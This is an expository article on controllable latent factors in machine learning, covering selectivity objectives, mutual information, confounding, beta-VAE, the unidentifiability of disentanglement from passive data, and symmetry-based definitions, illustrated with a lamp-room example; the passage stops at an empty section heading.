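# Controllable Latent Factors as a Learning Objective

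## What does it mean for an agent to control part of its world?

Controllable latent factors are the properties of a world that an agent can change by acting but that its sensors do not measure directly. An agent with a camera, for example, receives pixels and has to work out for itself that some of them show a lamp and that its actions can turn the lamp on or off. The study of such factors draws on two branches of machine learning. Representation learning is used to find short, useful descriptions of raw data. Reinforcement learning is used to train agents, which are programs that choose a series of actions and learn from the results. In a 2017 proposal that combines the two, the agent learns a good description of its world by finding out what it can change.

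### A room with a lamp

A small room with a lamp can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The lamp is an example from *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) by Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris. It has a power switch, which turns the bulb on and off, and a colour switch, which changes the light between warm and cold. The room also has a window that lets in daylight, a screen with a flickering picture, and a sensor that disconnects the power switch while the daylight is strong. The agent watches through a camera, and at each moment it can press the power switch, press the colour switch, or do nothing.

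The *state* is the full condition of the room at one moment, made up of the bulb, the colour setting, the daylight and the picture. Each of these four is a *factor of variation*, a property whose changes explain changes in what the agent observes. The *observation* is the camera image, which consists of thousands of pixel values and is affected by all four factors. An image can contain less information than the state (a dark bulb shows no colour), but the methods in this field mostly assume that the state can be determined from the image, so we assume that a mark on the switch also shows the colour setting.

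A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "press power half the time, otherwise do nothing". The *transition probability* T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s. If these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, the world is a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning.

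The agent is not given the four factors. It has an *encoder* f, usually a neural network, which turns an image x into a *representation*, a short list of numbers called features. A *decoder* g turns the features back into an image. Training adjusts both to lower the *reconstruction error*, ½‖x − g(f(x))‖², which is half the sum of the squared differences between the true pixels and the rebuilt ones. A low error means that the features hold enough information to redraw the room, but not that any single feature stands for anything. *Independently Controllable Features* (Bengio, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) explains that scrambling the features with any reversible function leaves the error unchanged if the decoder first undoes the scrambling.

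The lamp's state is a pair (p, c), where p is the bulb (0 off, 1 on) and c is the colour (0 warm, 1 cold). One encoder outputs (p, c) and another outputs (p + c, p − c). A decoder can recover the lamp's state from either output, so both allow the same reconstruction error. Suppose the agent presses the power switch at night, when the bulb is off and the colour is cold. The first encoder's output changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1), and the second's changes from (1, −1) to (2, 0). The same press changes one feature of the first encoder's output but both features of the second's.

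The central idea of Bengio and colleagues is that the factors behind the data "can be identified by figuring out what the agent can control". The things an agent can change separately are clues to the separate causes of what it sees. Bengio and colleagues use this idea to build a training objective called selectivity, which rewards a policy for changing its own feature and no other. But these are only clues. If a lamp had a single button that always changed its power and colour together, the agent would have no grounds for telling the two properties apart, and a factor that no action affects leaves no evidence of this kind. Bengio and colleagues concede that they make strong assumptions about the environment, and compare them to regularizers, which are preferences added to a learning problem that otherwise has too many solutions.

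### Sorting the room

A factor is *controllable* if its next value depends on the agent's action. It is *independently controllable* if some policy can change it while leaving the other factors as they would have been. A factor can be controllable without being independently controllable. In Taxi, a small grid game that Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues use as a test, the passenger can move only by riding in the taxi, so no policy can move the passenger and leave the taxi where it would have been.

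Requiring other factors to be "as they would have been" is less strict than requiring them to be "unchanged". The 2017 definition required a policy that would "modify that factor only". This was adequate for its first test world, where a square moved about a pixel grid and nothing else happened. In the room, the picture flickers whatever the agent does, so if the definition required the picture to hold still, the agent would control nothing.

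What about the factors that the agent cannot change? Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, divide the state into three parts, y, w and e, and define them by the way the transition probability splits:

p(y′, w′, e′ | y, w, e, a) = p(y′ | y, w, a) · p(w′ | w) · p(e′ | e)

The action a appears only in the first term, so only y is controllable. That term also includes w, which changes on its own but affects what an action does to y. A factor is *control-relevant* if it belongs to y or w. The remaining factors, e, are *control-irrelevant* because actions neither change them nor depend on them for their effects.

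| Part of the room | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bulb on or off | Independently controllable (y) | The power switch changes it and leaves the rest alone |
| Light warm or cold | Independently controllable (y) | The colour switch changes it and leaves the rest alone |
| Daylight | Uncontrollable but control-relevant (w) | It decides whether the power switch works |
| Picture on the screen | Control-irrelevant (e) | It neither responds to the switches nor affects them |

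How much a factor affects the image is separate from how much it affects control, as daylight shows. At night, pressing the switch lights the bulb, but at noon it does nothing. An agent whose representation left out daylight could not predict when the switch would work. Without the sensor, daylight would belong in the last row with the picture. It would still change nearly every pixel in the image, but it would no longer affect what the switch does.

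Other work makes much the same distinction in different terms and with different examples. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) treats an obstacle that blocks a robot arm as relevant, and changing lighting or a video in the background as irrelevant. It also gives the example of a divided motorway, where an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained to reconstruct the input) would record every car beyond the barrier, even though none of them could ever meet the agent's car.

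Control also varies from moment to moment. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) points out that a robot arm can move an object only while touching it. Similarly, the bulb in the room is out of the agent's reach at noon. Calling a factor controllable therefore means that the agent can change it in some states, but not necessarily in the current one.

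None of these definitions includes a *reward*, the number by which a designer tells a reinforcement learner how well it is doing at a task. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), a fuller statement of the original proposal, describes learning "without any extrinsic reward signal". The method does give its policies a reward, but this reward is not extrinsic because it is computed from the agent's own features. The argument for leaving out the task is that tasks change. An agent rewarded only for lighting the room would have no reason to represent colour, and would have to start again when the next task was to make the light warm.

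*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts parts of the world by whether they are relevant to the reward as well as whether the agent can control them. In its example, a person opens a curtain to let in the sun. The curtain and the weather both affect the reward, but the person controls only the curtain. Opening it scares away a bird, which is therefore controllable but irrelevant to the reward. A distant plane is neither controllable nor relevant. The person can ignore the weather when planning, because opening the curtain is the best action whatever the weather. The agent with the lamp, however, does have to account for daylight, and Wang and colleagues make the same exception for wind when sailing.

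### How much control, in bits

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For an action A and a next state S′,

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

where H(S′) is the uncertainty about the next state and H(S′ | A) is what remains of it once the action is known.

Suppose the bulb is off and the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to press the power switch. Before the toss, the bulb is as likely to end up on as off, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the switch works perfectly, knowing the agent's choice removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the choice and the bulb's final state is 1 bit. Now suppose the wiring is bad, and the bulb ends up in the wrong state one time in ten, whether or not the agent pressed the switch. The bulb is still as likely to end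 up on as off, but knowing the choice now leaves an uncertainty of 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits. The choice therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about the bulb and none about the picture.

Suppose the bulb starts out on half the time and nobody records its starting state. Then, even with a perfect switch, knowing whether the switch was pressed doesn't help predict whether the bulb is on afterwards, so the mutual information is zero. Seitzer and colleagues therefore compute the mutual information separately for each current state and use the result as their measure of influence.

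### Observing and intervening

Mutual information measures dependence, which can exist without control. Suppose that the camera recorded a human resident for months before the agent arrived, always after dark and with the bulb off at the start. In half of the records, the evening news is on and the resident presses the lamp's power switch. In the other half, a late film is on and the resident goes to bed without touching the lamp. In this log, the press shares one bit of information with the picture on the screen but, because of the bad wiring, only 0.53 bits with the bulb. A learner that ranked factors by mutual information would conclude that the switch controls the television better than it controls the lamp. Comparing only records with the same programme does not solve the problem, because the resident's action does not vary within those records.

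The hour of the evening is a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and of its apparent effect. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) gives a general construction in which actions share more information with a signal they never affect than with one they cause.

An *intervention*, written do(A = a), sets a variable from outside its usual causes. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) illustrates this with visits to the doctor. People who visit a doctor are more often ill than others, so P(illness | visit) is high. Sending a person to the doctor does not make them ill, so P(illness | do(visit)) equals P(illness). An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to press the switch is intervening, because the toss does not depend on the hour. The one bit of information about the picture then vanishes, while the 0.53 bits about the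 bulb remain. Liu and colleagues use interventions to define an agent's reach. A signal is within reach if do(A = a) changes the signal's distribution after some delay, for at least one a. The delay allows for effects that take several steps to appear.

Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent can learn the effects of its actions from its own ordinary experience, without acting at random. The agent has access to everything that led it to act, and once a learner takes all the causes of an action into account, the observed and interventional probabilities are the same. Data recorded from others may omit some of those causes. In their example, a program learns to drive from human demonstrations. The human driver was reacting to the tail light of the car in front, but the program's data omit the tail light, so the program misjudges the effects of the driver's actions. The argument therefore requires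 the learner to retain the information that guided its choices. Acting at random is cruder but does not require this.

### Doing nothing as a comparison

An agent's effect is the difference between what happens when it acts and what would have happened anyway. Suppose the agent presses the power switch and the bulb lights, and at the same instant the picture turns from dark to bright for an unrelated reason. Comparing the world before and after the press would credit the agent with both changes. To avoid this, the agent can compare the result with what happens after a *no-op* action, one that does nothing.

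Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues make the comparison with the ratio T(s′ | s, a) / T(s′ | s, no-op). With the bad wiring, the bulb comes on with probability 0.9 after a press and 0.1 after a no-op. If the picture turns bright with probability 0.5 in either case, the ratio for both changes together is (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 9. The picture's probability cancels, so the ratio depends only on the bulb.

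There are other baselines, and the choice changes what counts as the agent's effect. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of attempts to limit an AI system's side effects, lists three: the world as it was when the agent started, the world if the agent had never acted, and the world if it stopped acting now. Under the first, the sunset counts as an effect of an agent that started at noon. A lamp that the agent lit an hour ago counts as its effect under the second baseline but not under the third. The no-op comparison is the third baseline limited to a single step, which suits a learner that needs to isolate the effect of one action.

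Not every agent has a harmless way of doing nothing. For example, a robot holding a cup affects the cup if it lets its arm go limp. Seitzer and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only whether different actions would lead to different next states. They accept that their test detects influence in a situation but doesn't identify which particular action exercised it.

### The line of work, 2017 to 2026

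After the two papers of 2017, Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, connected the objective to mutual information and causality. *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World* (2018) added a second network for obstacles that the agent cannot move, while Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, formalised the variables outside an agent's control. In 2022 Lamb and colleagues worked on inferring the agent's actions from its observations, and in 2025 Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues compared acting with not acting. In 2026 Liu and colleagues tested for control with randomised actions, and Bastankhah and colleagues studied the representations learned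 by maximising empowerment, the most information that an agent's choice of behaviour can carry about its future. By that autumn much of the interest had moved to world models, networks that predict how a scene will develop. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, calls such a model controllable only if it predicts what changes when the agent intervenes. *CF-JEPA* (2026) splits a world model's representation into controllable and uncontrollable parts without using rewards. Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, bring reward back as a second axis alongside controllability, and *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) maximises the influence of actions directly.

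## How do controllable factors differ from disentangled ones?

A disentangled representation has one feature for each factor of variation, whether or not any agent can change that factor. Researchers first tried to learn such representations from passive data, meaning large sets of still images with no agent and no record of what happened between one image and the next. A learner that sees photographs of the lamp but never a press of a switch needs another criterion for choosing the encoder that outputs (p, c) over the one that outputs (p + c, p − c). Researchers usually relied on statistical independence, the assumption that the value of one factor gives no information about the value of another.

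The assumption does help. Suppose that across the photographs the bulb and the colour behave like two separate tosses of a fair coin. Then p and c are independent, but p + c and p − c are not, because a sum of 2 means that both values are 1 and the difference is 0. A learner that looks for independent features can discard the second encoder without touching the lamp.

### The beta-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, turned this assumption into a training objective. Their method extends the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder gives each feature a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single value. The decoder receives a random draw from the bell curve, or Gaussian, with that mean and standard deviation. Training maximises

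L = E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where x is the image, z is the list of features, and the average E runs over the encoder's random draws.

The first term measures reconstruction. It is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the true image when it works from the noisy features. The second term compares q(z | x), the encoder's distribution for this image, with a fixed distribution p(z), the *prior*, in which every feature is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The comparison is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For a single feature it comes to

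½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A feature with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has no penalty, but it is pure noise and doesn't help the decoder. A feature with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 has a penalty of about 3.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The number β therefore sets how heavily the method penalizes information. At β = 1 the method is an ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues set β to 250 for photographs of celebrities and to 5 for images of chairs. A high β can make the reconstructions lose some fine detail.

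Penalising information can also favour independent features. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, split the average of the KL term into two parts. One is the mutual information between images and features. The other is the divergence between the prior and the distribution of the features over the whole data set. This second part can reach zero only if the features are independent. Two later variants, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, keep the ordinary VAE objective and add a separate penalty on dependence between features. Another, DIP-VAE, penalises the covariances between features.

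### Why independence does not fix the axes

Independent features need not be the true factors, as Higgins and colleagues themselves noted in 2017. In the photographs of the lamp, let m be 1 when p and c are equal and 0 when they differ. Like p and c, p and m then behave as separate tosses of a fair coin and together determine the lamp's state. An encoder that outputs (p, m) passes any test of independence, even though pressing the power switch changes both features.

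With continuous factors, there are infinitely many such alternatives. Replace the two switches with dials, and let z₁ be the brightness and z₂ the warmth of the light, each an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre. The rotation preserves that distance, because u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂². So u₁ and u₂ have the same joint density and are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder can undo the rotation, as it can any reversible scrambling. A world whose factors are z and a world whose factors are u therefore produce every image with the same probability.

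Turning one dial changes one coordinate of z but both coordinates of u. If the brightness goes from 1 to 2 while the warmth stays at 1, z changes from (1, 1) to (2, 1), and u changes from (0, 1.41) to (0.71, 2.12). Still photographs don't show a dial being turned, so collecting more of them only gives a better estimate of a distribution that the two worlds share.

Locatello and colleagues proved that the same problem arises for any two or more independent factors that have a probability density, Gaussian or not. Their proof turns the factors into Gaussians, mixes them, and turns them back:

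1. Replace each factor's value with the probability that the factor takes a value no higher than that. The results are uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch each uniform variable into a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply the list of Gaussians by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The new variables are still independent standard Gaussians, but each is a mixture of all the old ones.
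4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1.

The result, f(z), has the same distribution as z. But ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is non-zero for every i and j at almost every point, so changing any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z). Infinitely many matrices would work in step 3. In two dimensions, for example, any rotation works unless its angle is a multiple of 90 degrees.

Suppose a method finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. The same representation is completely entangled with respect to f(z), and the images don't show whether z or f(z) generated them. In a short follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues stress that this remains true even with infinite data. They also acknowledge that Hyvärinen and Pajunen reached a similar conclusion in 1999 about nonlinear independent component analysis, the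 recovery of independent signals from an unknown mixture.

The theorem covers arbitrary worlds, and real ones may have more structure. A learner can also have an *inductive bias*, a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The theorem implies that success needs both a bias in the learner and data that suit that bias.

The beta-VAE does have a bias, and in practice its features often line up with the factors. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) proposed an explanation. Using dSprites, a set of images of simple white shapes, they measured which factors a model encoded as they raised its information limit from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below about 5 nats the model encoded only the shape's position, because a misplaced shape gets nearly all the important pixels wrong. It began to encode size at around 6 nats, and the kind of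 shape and its rotation at higher limits. Their explanation was that factors that matter more to the reconstruction should be encoded more precisely, and a beta-VAE can vary the precision only from feature to feature, because it adds noise to each feature separately.

The dials show how this can stop the axes from rotating. Suppose the best encoding has σ = 0.1 for brightness and σ = 0.5 for warmth. A 45-degree rotation would give the noise in the two new features a covariance of (0.1² − 0.5²)/2 = −0.12, and a beta-VAE cannot produce correlated noise. If the two σ values were equal, the rotation would not make the objective worse. *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (2018) gives a similar explanation for a beta-VAE that usually separated the positions of two balls. The balls differed in size, so the larger one mattered more to the reconstruction. But the horizontal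 and vertical positions in dSprites received equal shares of the information throughout, so unequal precision can't explain why a model would prefer those axes to diagonal ones.

### Twelve thousand models

To find out how reliable such biases were, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, which would have taken about two and a half years on a single graphics processor. They combined six methods, all variants of the VAE, with six penalty strengths, seven data sets and 50 random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices made in training). The data sets were simple, such as dSprites and images of toy-like objects in varying poses, and every model used the same architecture. They scored disentanglement with six metrics, all computed using the true factors.

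The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, so a good run with a bad setting often scored higher than a bad run with a good setting.

Without labels, a practitioner cannot tell which runs were good. Reconstruction error and other label-free measures were little help. Locatello and colleagues also tried reusing settings that had scored well before. The resulting model did at least as well as one picked at random in 80.7% of trials when the metric and data set stayed the same. That figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the metric changed as well.

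They found no reliable sign that models with higher scores let a classifier learn from fewer examples. They point out that this is only weak evidence against disentanglement itself, because the methods did not reliably produce disentangled models. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covered more than 14,000 models and eight data sets, and also reported that the metrics disagree systematically with one another.

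Later researchers mostly accepted the theorem and looked for assumptions strong enough to avoid its conclusion. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) groups these attempts into constraints on the architecture, extra weighting terms in the loss, and partial supervision. Its own guarantee requires orthogonal Jacobians, meaning that small changes in different factors must alter the image in directions at right angles to each other. In the example of the two dials, a 45-degree rotation would break this condition unless both dials changed the image by the same amount. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) drops the assumption that the factors' values are statistically independent and instead assumes that the mechanisms by which they generate the data are independent. Locatello and colleagues had recommended moving away from static, unlabelled data altogether. They called learning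 by interaction a promising alternative, among others, and gave Thomas and colleagues' work on independently controllable factors as their example.

### A definition based on transformations

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos et al., 2018) defines disentanglement in terms of transformations of the world. Its example is an object on a grid that can move horizontally, move vertically, or change colour around a circle of hues. An object that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other. These transformations form a *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The group splits into three subgroups: horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes.

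Let f be the whole path from a state w of the world, through the image, to the agent's representation. Under the definition, f is disentangled with respect to a given split if it meets two conditions:

- Every transformation g of the world has a counterpart in the representation, so that f(g · w) = g · f(w). Transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then transforming the code.
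- The representation divides into parts, each of which only one subgroup affects.

The definition does not require the factors to be statistically independent, or each part of the representation to be a single number. Rotations of an object in three dimensions, for example, need a part with more than one number. A quarter turn about one axis followed by a quarter turn about another gives a different result in the reverse order. The group therefore does not split into three independent rotations, so the definition keeps all three in the same part.

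Disentanglement is defined relative to a split of the group, and a group can have several splits. At night, the lamp with two switches has a group of four operations: press nothing, press power, press colour, or press both. One split separates power presses from colour presses, and with respect to it (p, c) is disentangled. Another separates "press both" from colour presses, and with respect to it the disentangled representation is (p, m), because pressing both switches changes p but not m, and pressing the colour switch changes m but not p. Higgins and colleagues accept that the group alone often gives no reason to choose one split over another, and they suggest that an agent could find the natural one by acting. An agent whose only actions are the two separate presses has a reason to choose (p, c).

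### Why still images are not enough

Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, turned that suggestion into a theorem. In one world, an agent that repeats the same action changes its own colour from red to green to blue and back to red. In another, the order is red, blue, green. The two worlds contain the same states and can produce the same still images. But the action has different effects in them, so a representation that meets the first condition of the definition in one world fails it in the other. Their formula seems to overcount such worlds (it gives at least five alternatives for three colours, which have only two cyclic orders), but the argument needs only one alternative.

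"Interaction" here means only that a learner needs *transitions*, records of an image, an action and the next image, which somebody else could have collected. The theorem that shows this concerns the effects of actions, not the choice of axes. In the paper's experiments, with a disc moving on a wrap-around plane, a variant of the beta-VAE recovered the disc's horizontal and vertical position from still images alone. A second network, which predicted how each move changes those two features, needed transitions for its training.

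They then tried to learn the representation and the effects of actions together, with the added requirement that every action be a linear operation, a multiplication by a matrix. Two features are not enough for this. Repeated multiplication by a single number can't take a feature through more than two different values and back to the start, as a trip round the plane requires. Each direction needs a pair of features that rotate like the hand of a clock, so the representation needs four. A beta-VAE variant with four features available used only two of them. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' own model, Forward-VAE, adds a loss to the VAE objective,

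(A(a) · zₜ − zₜ₊₁)²

where A(a) is a learned matrix for action a, and zₜ and zₜ₊₁ are the features before and after it. Trained on 15,000 transitions, it learned matrices very close to the ideal rotations.

However, the designers had reserved one pair of features for horizontal moves and the other for vertical ones. When they removed this restriction and let the model learn each full matrix, it still predicted the effects of actions but no longer separated the two directions. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues also point out, on theoretical grounds, that rotating the features can leave an action-conditioned model's fit unchanged, which is why they add the comparison with a no-op. Records of actions provide evidence about the axes, but an objective has to use that evidence, and guaranteeing that it will succeed requires further assumptions.

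Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also tested whether the representations were useful by training a classifier to infer the agent's action from two successive states. The disentangled representations did modestly better when data were scarce or the classifier was small, but every representation reached 100% accuracy with enough data and a large enough classifier. The approach has limits even in small worlds. Eating an item can't be undone, so it can't belong to a group, and an obstacle on the plane breaks the symmetry of movement nearby, just as daylight at noon breaks the symmetry of the lamp.

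### Where the two aims part

A disentangled representation should have a feature for each factor of variation, even one the agent cannot change, such as the flickering picture in the lamp room. A beta-VAE might encode the picture before the lamp if the picture changes more pixels. An objective based on control gives the picture no feature of its own, because no policy can change it. *Independently Controllable Factors* acknowledges that its method cannot account for a world's own dynamics or the influence of other agents. Leaving out the picture does not harm the agent, but the same objective would also leave out daylight, which is control-relevant.

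Several methods therefore keep both kinds of information and separate them. *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World* does this with its second network. *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* (2022) instead divides a single representation in two and trains the controllable part with a predictor that receives the agent's action. The opposite mismatch is also possible. If the light is warm in every photograph, passive data don't show that its colour can vary, but an agent can discover this by pressing the colour switch once.

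**Factors can be correlated even if they can be changed separately.** Suppose the resident tends to turn both dials together, so that brightness and warmth have a correlation of 0.8. The true factors z are no longer independent, but the rotated features u₁ and u₂ are, with variances of 0.2 and 1.8. In the earlier example, the data gave no reason to choose between z and u. Here, a learner that looks for independent features has a reason to choose u, even though z is correct.

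*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports this failure in a study of 4,260 models, where existing methods left correlated factors entangled. According to its theoretical analysis, every generative model that matches the true model's likelihood in this setting is entangled. A small number of labels was enough to realign the features afterwards. An agent that can turn one dial at a time doesn't need those labels, because turning the brightness dial changes z₁ but not z₂, whatever the resident's habits were.

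**Factors that every action moves together.** Suppose the lamp with a single button for both power and colour was photographed in all four possible states, as earlier owners had left it. Power and colour vary independently in the photographs, so a passive learner with a suitable bias could separate them. The agent can't, because its button always changes both p and c. The button changes only one feature of (p, m), where m is whether bulb and colour match, so an objective that rewards separate control favours (p, m). This representation accurately reflects the agent's abilities, since the agent can switch the lamp between two states but can't alter m.

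*Independently Controllable Factors* tested an agent in MazeBase, a set of small two-dimensional games. The agent could move in four directions and also had an action that moved it down and left at once. The method learned no separate feature for the diagonal move, because the features for down and left already accounted for it. Without separate down and left moves, the agent would have had no such evidence for treating the two directions as different factors.

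Disentanglement is the better aim for describing, searching or editing a fixed collection of images. There are no actions to learn from, and the factors of interest, such as the age of a face or the angle of the light, are often ones that no agent could change. Disentanglement also suits a fairness audit, which may need to isolate a sensitive attribute, but attributes of people are often correlated, so the auditor will probably need some labels. For an agent that has to plan, separate control is the more useful aim, provided that the representation also keeps factors relevant to control, such as daylight. However, the features fit only one set of actions. If an engineer replaced the lamp's single button with two switches, an agent that had learned (p, m) would have to learn (p, c) instead.

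## How does an agent learn features that it can change one at a time?

Emmanuel Bengio, Valentin Thomas and their co-authors wrote two papers in 2017 and a third in 2018 on agents that learn features and policies together. Their methods pair each feature with its own policy and score the pair by selectivity.

### Selectivity

Suppose an encoder produces K features, f₁ to f_K. The agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, so feature k changes by |fₖ(s′) − fₖ(s)|. Bengio and colleagues define the selectivity of feature k as its share of the total change:

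sel(s, a, k) = E[ |fₖ(s′) − fₖ(s)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(s′) − fⱼ(s)| ]

The sum runs over all K features, and E averages over the states that the action can lead to. Selectivity is 1 if only feature k changes, and 0 if feature k doesn't change but another feature does. If no feature changes, for example because a wall blocks the agent, the ratio is 0/0, so a program needs a convention for this case.

Suppose a square is at position (x, y) on a pixel grid, and an action moves it one cell to the right. One encoder outputs (x, y). Its features change by 1 and 0, so their selectivities are 1 and 0. Another encoder outputs the same position with the axes rotated by 45 degrees, u₁ = (x − y)/√2 and u₂ = (x + y)/√2. Both features change by about 0.71, so each has a selectivity of 0.71/(0.71 + 0.71) = 0.5. A decoder can undo the rotation, so the two encoders allow the same reconstruction error, but the first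 scores higher on selectivity.

Selectivity does not determine the scale of a feature. An encoder that outputs x³ instead of x also has a selectivity of 1 for the move to the right.

The formula does not compare the action with a no-op, so changes that the agent did not cause also count in the total. If the flickering picture in the lamp room has its own feature, and that feature changes as much as the bulb's when the agent presses the power switch, the bulb's selectivity is only 0.5. An encoder can avoid this reduction by having no feature for the picture.

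### Training features and policies together

High selectivity alone doesn't ensure that the features describe the whole image, so the papers combine it with the reconstruction error. In *Independently Controllable Factors*, the second of the 2017 papers, training minimises

E[½‖s − g(f(s))‖²] − λ Σₖ E[Σₐ πₖ(a | s) · sel(s, a, k)]

where s is the image, g is the decoder, πₖ is the policy paired with feature k, and λ sets the weight of selectivity against reconstruction. For the moving square, suppose that one policy always moves right and the other always moves up. The sum of selectivities is 2 for the features (x, y) and 1 for the rotated features. The earlier paper used the logarithm of selectivity, which punishes low values much more heavily.

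The training loop repeats these steps:

1. Take a state from the environment.
2. Adjust the encoder and decoder to lower the reconstruction error.
3. For each k, adjust the encoder so that the actions of πₖ have higher selectivity for feature k.
4. For each k, adjust πₖ towards actions with higher selectivity for feature k.

Step 4 is ordinary reinforcement learning with selectivity as the reward. The program tries an action, measures the selectivity, and makes the action more likely if the selectivity exceeds a baseline b(s), such as the average reward. This is the REINFORCE method, whose gradient is the average of (sel − b(s)) · ∇ log πₖ(a | s).

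Steps 3 and 4 strengthen each other. Suppose f₁ happens to react slightly more to a move right than to a move up. Its policy starts to choose "right" more often, which further trains the encoder to make f₁ react to "right" alone. Bengio and colleagues started their policies with equal probabilities for all actions, and saw each policy quickly concentrate on a single action.

### What the actions allow

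For any action that changes something, the selectivities of all the features sum to 1, because they are shares of one total. An action with selectivity 1 for one feature therefore has selectivity 0 for every other. If K features are all to reach selectivity 1 in some state, the agent needs at least K different actions there. More generally, if the agent has M actions, then even with the best choice of policies

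Σₖ maxₐ sel(s, a, k) ≤ Σₐ Σₖ sel(s, a, k) ≤ M

so adding more features than actions brings no further reward. A lamp with a single button can support only one fully selective feature. One way round this limit is to let each policy run for several steps before measuring the change. Four actions make 64 different three-step sequences, although many of them end in the same place.

The actions also determine which features score well. Suppose the square can move only diagonally. A move up and to the right changes both x and y by 1, but it changes u₂ by √2 and does not change u₁.

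| Action | Selectivities of x and y | Selectivities of u₁ and u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Up | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Up and right | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| Down and right | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

With the straight moves, the best total is 2 for (x, y) and 1 for the rotated features. The diagonal moves swap these totals. The square and the pixels are the same in both cases, so the features an agent learns this way describe its actions as well as its world.

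Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, prove a related result for physical experiments. In their setting, an action is a measurement that leaves the object's hidden properties unchanged. For example, one experiment measures the gravitational force on an object, which depends on its mass m, and another measures the force on it from an electric field, which depends on its charge q. A representation is minimal if each experiment uses only as many features as its outcome requires. If a learner can run each experiment alone as well as both together, every minimal representation separates m from q. The features (m, m + q) are not minimal, because predicting the electric force would take both features even though the outcome is a single number.

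If the learner can never run the electric experiment alone, the features (m, m + q) also qualify, and only the mass is sure to get its own feature. More generally, Muñoz-Gil and colleagues show that the learner separates the features that several experiments share from the rest.

### Raising a feature

A move left undoes a move right, so the two change the same features by the same amounts, and selectivity does not distinguish them. *Directed selectivity* does, because it drops the absolute value in the numerator. A policy then earns a reward only for raising its feature, so lowering the feature requires another policy.

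In the first experiments, the encoder had four features for a square with only two coordinates. It learned them in opposed pairs, with one feature rising and another falling as x increased, and the same for y. If the two features in a pair have the same scale, a move right raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, so the directed selectivity is 0.5. The total for the four policies is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. Two features with a selectivity of 1 and two unused features would give the same total. But Bengio and colleagues used log(1 + sel) as the reward for directed selectivity, which favours the pairs, because 4 ln 1.5 ≈ 1.62 while 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39.

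Direction also matters when an agent has both straight and diagonal moves. Suppose the square can move in the four straight directions and also diagonally down and left. The features (y, x − y) now have the same undirected selectivity as (x, y), because the diagonal move changes only y and a move left changes only x − y. But no single action reverses the diagonal move. To raise y, a policy has to move up, which also lowers x − y. With opposed pairs of features, the directed total is therefore 1.75 for (y, x − y) and 2 for (x, y).

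### Replacing numbers with vectors

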